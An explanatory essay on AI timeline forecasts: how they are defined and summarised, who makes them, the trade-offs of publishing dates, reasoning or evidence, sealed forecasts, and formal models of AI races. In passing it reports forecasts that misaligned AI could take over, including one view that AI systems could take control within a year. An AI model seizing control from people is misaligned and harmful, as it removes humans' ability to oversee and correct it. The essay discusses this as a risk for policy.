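# Publishing and Withholding AI Timeline Forecasts: How Disclosure Affects Policy

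## What an AI timeline forecast is and how one can be released

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as automating AI research or doing most human work. Independent researchers, survey organisations and AI companies make these forecasts. Governments can use them to judge how soon they need safety rules or plans for lost jobs, and they would need different measures for a milestone expected next year than for one expected in 2050. Some forecasters publish their forecast with all their reasoning and evidence. Others publish only a date, show the evidence to a few selected people, or withhold the forecast entirely.

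Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have shortened greatly in a few years. The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in spring 2026, cites Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, "short" timelines meant 10 to 20 years. People with "long" timelines saw no sign that human-level AI would arrive within 30 years, or perhaps even this century. By 2026, many of the sceptics expected it in only 10 or 20 years. On the prediction site Metaculus, the average forecast fell over five years from about 50 years away to about five.

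### The parts of a forecast

A forecast needs a milestone, and the most common one, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a poor choice because it has no settled definition. Loosely, it means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Depending on whose definition is used, "AGI by 2030" is already true, likely, about as likely as not, or improbable. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best existing models already counted as AGI, which would make the claim already true. Ord, who mentions the piece, uses a slightly stricter standard. Metaculus asks its users about two versions, and around the middle of 2026 their date was September 2027 for a "weakly general" system and November 2030 for a "general" one. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it even odds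 of arriving by 2034. The median in a spring 2026 expert survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, was 2050.

Different people made these forecasts, so some of the spread reflects disagreement about AI rather than about definitions. The two Metaculus questions are a better comparison because each drew between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters on the same site. The stricter definition, "general" rather than "weakly general", added about three years to the forecast. Both questions require that the system be "publicly announced", so one that a company built and kept secret would not resolve either question.

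Nobody can score a forecast afterwards unless it defines what it predicts. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, published on October 8, 2026, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions every year, and he counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. He also requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether such predictions can be scored, points out that the AGI entry has no definition, so this rule can't be applied to it. The expert panel, by contrast, had a threshold: AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost.

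Other forecasters avoid the word and choose narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an "Automated Coder" in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's later *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two more demanding milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would rather rely on than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks.

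All of these are capabilities. Their effects on society may come later, and Alexander forecasts the delay separately. He gives a 25% chance that less than three years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and a 50% chance that less than ten will. His middle estimates therefore put the change in working life in the 2040s. A labour ministry needs that date, but an agency worried about the theft of AI models needs to know when the capabilities will arrive.

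The second part is the probability distribution. A single year in a headline usually stands for a spread of possible dates, which people summarise in different ways. The median is the date with even odds of arrival before and after it, and the mode is the single most likely date. Ord's example is a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo had published by the spring of 2026, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, because much of the probability lay in a long tail of later dates. The median was 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths, ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. The forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later than that. It could fairly be summarised as "2028",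 "2030" or "some time between next year and the 2050s". Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates.

In a survey, "median" instead means the middle respondent's answer, which does not show how unsure that person was.

Readers lose a forecast's conditions more easily than any other part. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". To use invented numbers, a forecaster might give a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and 20% with one, and think a slowdown 30% likely. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%. Someone who sees only the 60% will conclude that the forecaster thinks the milestone likely by then, when the forecaster thinks it slightly less likely than not. The Forecasting Research Institute used a different kind of condition. It asked for the chance that more than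 half of its panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then for the year if that happens. Someone who answers 80% to the first part and gives even odds by 2050 to the second believes there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

Finally, a forecast includes its evidence and the method that turns that evidence into a date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes measurements of the length of the software tasks the models can complete. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their Automated Coder date closer, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in Kokotajlo's case. They relied mostly on those measurements, which any reader could look up. The method can matter as much as the data. In one November post, Lifland and colleagues used different methods to get dates for the superhuman AI researcher that were more than a year apart. Extending the trend in how much AI staff say the tools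 speed up their work gave mid-2028, while extending the trend in the models' research judgement gave July or September 2027. The group's full model, limited to the runs that matched METR's latest estimates for Anthropic, gave a median of February 2027.

### Who makes forecasts and what each can see

Independent forecasters such as the AI Futures Project, Ord and Alexander mostly work from public test results, company announcements and whatever insiders choose to disclose. Their advantage is that they have time to build an explicit model, show its assumptions and change it in public.

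Survey organisations can measure how far informed people disagree, which no single forecaster can do. In 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of researchers who had presented work at the top AI conferences when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Ord reports that the expected dates came about 30% closer between the two surveys, while individual answers still varied widely. Survey results go out of date between rounds. Prediction platforms such as Metaculus keep a running average of forecasts, so they also record how opinion moved after a given piece of news.

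According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 article on Astral Codex Ten, AI systems equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested systems from about a year earlier on conditional questions (how likely one event is if another happens), they did significantly worse. Most timeline forecasts are conditional, so success on traditional questions doesn't yet settle how far to trust AI systems' timeline forecasts.

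AI companies have evidence that everyone else wants, including what their unreleased models can do, how much computing power they have on order, and how their own researchers work. Anthropic, for instance, grades its research tasks by how much of the work AI does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the figure for August 2026, up from below 1% in February. "Leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. Outsiders get the percentage but not the task records. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outside observers and policymakers struggle to tell how fast progress is accelerating because most research happens inside the leading companies. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement.

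Evidence from inside an AI company isn't always strong. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times faster, and that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

Evaluators can see company data that the public cannot. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026, and it has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Such an evaluator can compare companies that do not share their data with one another, but it sees only what each company agrees to show and publishes only what that company allows.

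Governments can draw on intelligence about foreign AI programmes, which no private forecaster has, and some can require companies to hand over information. They also know more than anyone else about one of the conditions, whether there will be a deliberate slowdown, because that depends partly on their own plans.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months took between six and 18. This may be because insiders know something outsiders don't. A simpler explanation is that company leaders are always optimistic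 and happened to make these forecasts during a period of fast progress. Eighteen months is too short to tell which explanation is right.

### Forms of release

The forms of release below run roughly from least to most open. Checking a forecast can mean testing its reasoning now or waiting to see whether its date was right.

| Form of release | Who can check it | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The people who made it | The organisation that holds it |
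| Circulated to a few people | The recipients, if the evidence comes with it | The recipients, within any promise of secrecy |
| Closed briefing | The people in the room, mainly by asking questions | Those who attended, often without being free to cite it |
| Classified | Officials with clearance and a need to know | The same officials, who cannot show the public their grounds |
| Public conclusion only | Nobody outside can test the reasoning; anyone can score the date later if the milestone is clear | Anyone willing to take the source's word |
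| Public with redactions | Anyone, for the visible part; only those who saw the original, for the rest | Anyone, with some trust in the author |
| Public with full evidence | Anyone with the skill and the time | Anyone |

The order is approximate. A classified document may reach far more readers than a briefing to three ministers, and a company may act more decisively on a private forecast than any government does on a public one.

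The same evidence can also exist in public and private versions. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 and kept a fuller version private. METR read both and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers with only the public version could not have discovered the understatement by reading it closely.

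Redaction, the removal of passages before release, can take out minor details or much of the evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four AI companies, states at the start that its redactions hid nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. A reader who trusts that statement can treat the report as nearly complete. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful from METR's later assessment of the company, so the public version is closer to a conclusion with some supporting evidence.

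A forecast's openness is also limited by how well outsiders can check its inputs. Lifland and colleagues set out their methods, parameters and doubts in detail, which puts their November forecast in the last row of the table. But its biggest source was that same assessment of Anthropic. Outsiders can check every step from METR's estimate to the predicted date, but they have to take the estimate itself largely on trust.

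### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

The table gives the latest figures from some prominent forecasters. It includes the date of each forecast because those made before November 2026 could not reflect METR's findings.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
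| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| *State of AI Report*, in Lee | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | "Weakly general" AI | September 2027 (range September 2026 to November 2029) |
| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | "General" AI | November 2030 (range March 2028 to October 2036) |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | By June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
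| Ord, in Forethought | Spring 2026 | AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over if misaligned | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, as the panel judges it | Median 2050 |

After reading METR's findings, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, changed his forecast less than the AI Futures Project did. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case rather than a possibility. He would still be surprised if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could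 take control within six to 12 months.

Companies tend to publish goals, which are easy to mistake for forecasts. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, a target date with no probability attached.

Ord cites a slower forecast from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. The panel's forecast of 2050 is even later, though its experts have been raising their estimates of AI's impact. The share who thought "technology of the century" the most likely description rose from 38% in the survey's first round to 53% in the spring of 2026.

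These people would probably disagree less than the gap between 2027 and 2050 suggests if they all answered the same question on the same day. Their milestones differ, and most of the forecasts with later dates were made in the spring. The forecasts also depend on one another. Alexander wrote that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, siding with the later of its members' dates, and the group has since moved those dates earlier. Several forecasts that change together after a single report may amount to only one piece of evidence.

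## Deciding whether to release the date, the reasoning or the evidence

A forecaster can release a date, the reasoning for it and the evidence behind that reasoning separately, and each carries different risks. Suppose someone expects AI to automate AI research by 2029. A rival company could do little with the date alone. It could do more with the reasoning if the forecaster argues that two particular training methods would work together and that nobody has combined them yet. The evidence might include an AI company's confidential test results, and releasing those would break a promise even if it didn't speed up AI.

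Much of the vocabulary for these risks comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. A "data hazard" comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An "idea hazard" comes from a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, which might be all a capable team needs. An "attention hazard" comes from drawing attention to something already public, which saves an adversary the trouble of searching for it.

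Roughly, a forecast's evidence can be a data hazard, its reasoning an idea hazard and its date an attention hazard. The match isn't exact, because a date can do more than draw attention. Bostrom points out that merely demonstrating that something is possible can help others copy it, and a company comes close to such a demonstration if it publishes a near date after testing its own unreleased models.

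Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so it excludes the harm from a wrong date, such as a needless panic. The remedy for a wrong date is a better forecast. Bostrom also left open how these hazards compare with the benefits of information, so a forecaster who finds one in a forecast still has to weigh it against the benefits of release.

### What withholding can prevent

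The case for secrecy is strongest for the reasoning. A forecaster who says that AGI is near because of a particular method may be showing rivals how to build it, whereas a date alone gives them no instructions. This is especially likely if the method is obscure, or if most researchers doubt it and the forecaster has new evidence that it works. Scaling, the practice of making existing kinds of model much larger, was once a doubted method. Some people close to the AI companies suspect that talk of short timelines encouraged research on scaling, which encouraged OpenAI to build larger models sooner, though nobody has measured the effect. Similarly, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues suggest in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that DeepMind's Chinchilla paper on scaling may have increased the number of organisations able to develop powerful language models.

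The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI safe, turned this worry into a policy in November 2018. In *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), its director Nate Soares announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them. Some of MIRI's ideas might resemble interval arithmetic, a way of keeping track of rounding errors in computer calculations. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so there is no reason to fear publishing it. Others might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought it very hard to predict what a new idea would lead to, and he wanted "potentially very long" delays before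 release.

He also had a practical reason. MIRI's researchers, himself included, had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside. Researchers can get this benefit by working in private and still publish the finished work.

MIRI's policy covered research results, not forecast dates, but Soares connected it to timelines. He wrote that if existing methods were already on the brink of AGI, MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence how companies built it, so publishing them would matter less. He did not rely on this argument because MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines. By the same logic, a forecaster who publishes a 2028 date gives rivals almost nothing if the date rests on methods every company already uses, but could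 give them a great deal if it rests on an overlooked method.

Other organisations were also becoming more cautious. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) notes that OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's step was useful if only because it "generates data" about the consequences. Soon afterwards, OpenAI chose not to release its language model GPT-2 at first. Clark revisited that decision in an essay five years later (Willison, 2024).

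Withholding a date is harder to justify. The usual reason is the fear that publishing an early date will start a race. In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build artificial intelligence, and many Americans feared that Japan would pull ahead. A group of American companies set up a joint research consortium, and the US Defense Department began a large programme of its own, partly in response. By 1992 the Japanese project had missed many of its goals, but its ambitious public target had already helped to start a race. According to Wasil and colleagues, companies in such a race that think their rivals are close behind spend less on safety, which puts pressure on more careful companies to do the same. Researchers use formal models of races to try to specify when this happens.

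There is less evidence that dates cause panic. Bostrom describes an "evocation hazard", in which a vivid description sets off reactions that a dry account of the same events would not. If the vividness is the problem, a forecaster can still publish the date, in a table of probabilities instead of a story about a catastrophe.

Forecasters can also lose credibility if the date they predicted passes without the event. In March 2025, Clark, by then at Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that he wanted to be more open about his belief that powerful AI would probably arrive during the current presidential term (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 405*). But he worried about advocating policies that would make sense only if he was right. He also warned that people who publicise or demonstrate particular misuses of AI to get policymakers' attention risk being seen as Chicken Little. If the misuse never happens,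 policymakers may ignore the next warning, and the publicity might also give someone the idea.

Clark's comparison also fits dates well, though he did not apply it to them. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast gave only a 27% chance of arrival by 2028, its most likely year. Even if that forecast was perfectly calibrated, a reader who remembered only "2028" had nearly a three in four chance of later concluding that he had been wrong, and could then have stopped trusting him.

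Forecasters can also lose credibility by predicting dates that are too late. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won gold in July 2025. Todd found that this has been the more common mistake recently. Fear of raising a false alarm is therefore a good reason to publish the whole probability distribution, rather than a later date than the forecaster believes.

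### What publishing makes possible

Outsiders can correct an argument only if they can see it. In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, posted a long draft forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) gave readers the full text and a quantitative Python model. The organisation Ought connected the model to its forecasting platform so that people could see one another's estimates for the inputs.

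Cotra's one request was that readers of the report not "share it widely in a low-bandwidth way", for instance by posting only the key graphics on Facebook or Twitter. She explained that the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view and that the report might contain errors. Many of the numbers were still changing. She let anyone read the reasoning but tried to discourage people from sharing the date without it, which is the opposite of what someone worried about idea hazards would do.

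Nobody was obliged to follow the request, and it could not last. When Cotra revised her forecast in August 2022, a forum post announced the change under the title "Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040". Sharing the reasoning openly worked better. The forum page for *Draft report on AI timelines* lists more than a hundred later posts and comments that link to it, including several reviews and a critical post from February 2026. One reader called the report the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines, then argued that Cotra had substantially overestimated the computing power that transformative AI would need. If she had published only "2050", that reader would have had no particular assumption to dispute.

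Withholding forecasts and the reasoning behind them hinders people who already take AI seriously. Safety researchers may plan around wrong dates, or spend months working out arguments that somebody else has already rejected. They also find it harder to coordinate, because each has to guess what the others believe.

Publication also lets the public consent or object. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo explains why he no longer thinks openness about AGI development is bad for humanity. He had thought it would intensify a race that someone careless or power-hungry would win. He came to think that the race was largely happening anyway, and that rivals would go about as fast as they could whether or not a company announced its milestones. He also expected the Chinese government to find out what American companies had built even if the American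 public did not. He notes that the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project even though Congress did not.

Kokotajlo had also paid too little attention to the concentration of power. He had hoped that good people would get to AGI first, but now thought that even they would be tempted to abuse it. If AGI were developed in secret, a few dozen people would judge whether it was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. He estimated that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. He still opposed releasing everything. He thought the public should know what the latest systems can do and outside scientists should be able to study them, but terrorists should not get the model weights, the files needed to run a copy.

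Kokotajlo's essay is about capabilities that already exist, but the argument about consent applies at least as strongly to forecasts. If a company privately expects to automate its research within a year, outsiders can object usefully only if they hear about it beforehand. The argument about racing depends on the claim that companies are already going as fast as they can. If they aren't, an announcement could make them speed up. Kokotajlo says he isn't confident in his conclusions, and he accepts that openness would let some bad actors learn things sooner.

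Secrecy can also give a group authority it hasn't earned. An organisation might say that AGI will probably arrive within 20 years, but that it can't explain why because the explanation would bring AGI closer. Outsiders can't disprove this, and the organisation can profit from believing it, since donors and governments give more money to AI projects when AI seems near. The belief may be sincere, because people easily come to believe what benefits them. Some American computer scientists later admitted privately that colleagues might have exaggerated the threat from Japan's Fifth Generation project to win government funding. Bostrom makes a similar point about secrecy in general, quoting the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that many insiders owe their power mainly to their access to classified information.

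In 2019, AI safety researchers argued publicly about whether to keep the reasoning behind timeline forecasts secret, and those who defended secrecy compared AI with nuclear weapons. A physicist in the 1930s who thought a bomb was possible had good reason to keep quiet, although nobody could have checked whether the silence was justified. Someone who expects AGI soon because two technologies fit together would make it more likely by saying so. They may be unable to explain why the subject is dangerous without giving the idea away, so a rule that treats every such person as a fraud would punish the honest ones.

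The nuclear comparison justifies hiding a mechanism, but not the date, the forecaster's confidence or the general kind of argument. It also assumes that the secret idea is right, and most ideas about how to build AGI have been wrong. The more likely an idea is to be wrong, the less a rival gains from reading it and the more its author gains from criticism. However, AI progress since 2019 has been much closer to what people with short timelines expected. Their critics were right that outsiders could not test a secret argument, but that did not make its conclusion false.

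Bostrom adds a more general reason for openness, which he calls a "norm hazard". Norms of truthful reporting are fragile, and people weaken them whenever they make a convenient exception. If forecasters withhold or adjust their dates to influence how people react, readers will start to discount every date, including those from forecasters who never did this.

### Whether dates distract from the risk

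Some campaigners for a pause in AI development want people to talk much less about when AGI will arrive. They argue that a pause is worth having whether AGI is two years away or ten. They say detailed forecasts make people quibble over the year, frighten newcomers without helping them decide what to do, and lead people to abandon good projects. Someone whose work would peak in 2029 may drop it after reading a forecast with a median of 2028, then spend months looking for a quicker but worse project.

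*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, warns that superhuman AI would kill everyone. A page in the book's online supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, declines to say when anyone will build it. It points out that when Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in a 1939 letter, he knew the technology was possible but couldn't have known that the first weapon would be ready for testing in six years. It also cites the move to earlier dates on Metaculus as evidence that AI progress keeps surprising forecasters.

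But the supplement concedes that Szilard's missing date would have been very valuable. The value of a date depends on the decision it informs. Clark lists several measures that he thinks are worth taking whether powerful AI arrives in 2030, 2035 or 2040, including independent testing organisations and better monitoring of the economy. Someone who wants only those measures can ignore most timeline forecasts. Clark also lists measures that would be serious mistakes if AI came late, such as mandatory testing before release, or security strict enough to make a company's staff miserable. A government considering those measures needs to know how likely AI is to arrive early. In the essay quoted in *GPT2 five years on*, Clark prefers advocating a few ideas that are "robustly good in all futures" to betting confidently on one future.

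Someone who abandons a project because the median forecast is 2028 has misread the date. Under that forecast, work that peaks in 2029 could still be useful about half the time. Forecasters can prevent this misreading by publishing the full distribution and explaining it.

### Options between publication and silence

Wasil and colleagues write that publication is not "all or nothing", since an organisation can choose what to release, to whom and when. They start from the fact that an organisation can publish later what it withholds now, but can't take back what it has published. That is a good argument for delay when the information keeps its value, as a scientific result usually does, but a forecast loses value over time. If a group expects a milestone in two years and waits six months before telling anyone, it has used up a quarter of the warning. Kokotajlo left his own essay on secrecy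 in his drafts for about a year and wished he had released it sooner.

Delaying release therefore suits the reasoning better than the date. The delay also needs a limit, because without one the easiest decision each month is to wait another month. A group can set the limit in advance, say 12 months or the day someone else publishes the same method, whichever comes first.

A forecaster can also publish a conclusion, withhold some of the reasoning behind it, and say how much the withheld part changes the forecast. One way is to give two median dates, for example 2033 based on public arguments alone and 2030 based on all the arguments. Readers can then use the earlier date if they trust the forecaster and the later one if they distrust private arguments, and they can all see that the withheld reasoning moves the median by three years.

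Rivals can also notice when the published reasoning doesn't fully support a forecast, and they may start looking for what was withheld. In the 1970s the United States justified its Space Shuttle on the grounds of cost, but the figures didn't support this. Soviet officials concluded that the Shuttle must have a secret purpose and built a similar vehicle to be prepared. There was no secret purpose, but if there had been, they might have found it by asking what the Americans knew. Bostrom likewise warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can convince an adversary that it is valuable. A vague description of the withheld material ("an argument about training methods") reveals less to rivals than a precise one, but it also gives honest readers less information for judging the forecast.

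A forecaster can reduce some of this distrust by showing the withheld part to a reviewer whom both sides trust. The reviewer then reports whether the argument is sound and whether publishing it would be dangerous, without revealing the argument itself. The choice of reviewer matters, because a friend who already shares the forecaster's views is unlikely to persuade people who distrust the forecaster.

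A sealed forecast lets people check later what a forecaster believed earlier. Wasil and colleagues propose that AI companies store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories, and an independent forecaster can get much the same result with ordinary software:

1. Write the full forecast in a file and add a long random string, so that nobody can work out the contents by testing likely dates.
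2. Run the file through a cryptographic hash function, which turns it into a short code. Changing a single character of the file would change the code.
3. Publish the code, along with the date on which the file will be opened.
4. On that date, release the file. Anyone can run the same function and check that the codes match.

A forecaster can seal a forecast by publishing a code computed from the file that contains it. When the file is opened, the code proves that the forecast existed when the code was published and that nobody has altered it since. Sealing gives no one any warning in the meantime. It is also easy to abuse, because a forecaster could seal ten forecasts and open only the one that came true. The forecaster should therefore publish the code with a promise to open the file whatever happens and a list of every other forecast they have sealed.

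When several people hold the same information and any of them can release it, the least cautious one decides for everybody. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose, for illustration, that ten researchers have the same dangerous idea, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Wasil and colleagues recommend that companies set up review boards with members from their safety and security teams, and that researchers complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing. A small forecasting group can at least consult someone more worried than its own members.

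The curse doesn't justify withholding everything. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because people already share too little information and ignorance can also be dangerous.

### A procedure, with an invented example

Suppose a group of five independent researchers has forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, with a median of 2029 and an 80% interval from 2027 to 2042. Besides public data, the group has an unpublished idea about how two training methods could work together, and some figures that an AI company gave it in confidence. It could decide what to release as follows.

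1. **Separate the parts.** The group works out its forecast again without each private item. Public evidence alone gives a median of 2031. Adding the company's figures makes it 2030, and adding the idea makes it 2029.

2. **Estimate what a rival would gain.** The figures describe work that has already happened and contain no methods, so they would help a rival only slightly. The group gives its idea a 40% chance of being right. If it is right, there is a 25% chance that no leading company is already pursuing it, and then a 50% chance that one would read about it and act. Multiplying these gives a 5% chance that publication would speed up a competitor.

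3. **Estimate what secrecy would cost.** There is a 60% chance that the idea is wrong. In that case the group's median is a year too early, and critics who never see the idea can't correct it. The group decides that it would rather not take a 5% risk that it can't undo, but that somebody outside must check the idea. It sends the idea to two reviewers, one of whom is known to doubt short timelines.

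4. **Keep promises.** The group has no right to publish the company's figures. It asks whether it may give a rough range, and the company refuses. The group can still say that it has seen confidential figures and that they moved its median by a year.

5. **Publish the date now.** The date gives rivals little that they couldn't get from other forecasts, and the warning loses value every month. The group publishes the full distribution, the definition of the milestone, the public data and both medians, 2031 and 2029.

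6. **Look for leaks.** Readers can now subtract the confidential figures' one year from the total gap of two, and learn that something else is worth another year. The group decides to call this "an unpublished technical argument" and say nothing about training methods.

7. **Set an end to the secrecy.** The group seals a file containing the idea and publishes its code. It promises to open the file in 12 months, or earlier if someone else publishes the same combination of methods. If the reviewers find that the idea doesn't work, it has no reason to wait. It publishes the idea along with their objections and moves its median to 2030.

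## How releasing a forecast can change what it predicts

Some companies, investors and governments may change their plans after reading a timeline forecast, which could change when the predicted milestone arrives. An early date might make AI companies race harder or persuade a government to slow them down. Researchers have modelled both kinds of effect, though mostly without AI timelines in mind. Some have studied how competitors in a technology race behave when they learn more about one another. Others, mainly economists, have asked whether a public forecast can still be right if people react to it.

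### What competitors do with information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. The model has four parts:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
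- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. If µ is 10, differences in capability usually matter more than that point, but if µ is 0.1, skipping precautions decides the race. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level, and compared three cases.

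In the no-information case, the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But the chance of disaster also rises by ε in the one in *n* races it would have won anyway, a loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

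With private information, each team knows only its own capability, *x*. Strong teams can take precautions and still probably win, while weak teams skimp on safety. In equilibrium, a team's level of precaution is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. The winner is therefore unlikely to be reckless unless every team is weak.

With public information, every team knows the others' capabilities, and the risk the leader takes depends on the gap Δ between its capability and the second team's. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking benefits the second team only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can raise its safety to Δ/*e* without losing its lead. Even a very capable leader will therefore take large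 risks if its rival is close behind.

For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability µ | Enmity *e* | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. In the second row, where both enmity and µ are low, teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. This is an exception to the claim in the abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* that danger increases the more teams know about one another. As µ grows, public information becomes more dangerous than private information, because two closely matched teams are enough to produce a reckless winner, whereas with private information all the teams have to be weak.

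Adding teams usually increases the risk. When µ is 2 and *e* is 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 42% to 67% under public information.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is called the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 1, a lead of half a point wins 62% of the time, and when *m* is 10 it wins 99%. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

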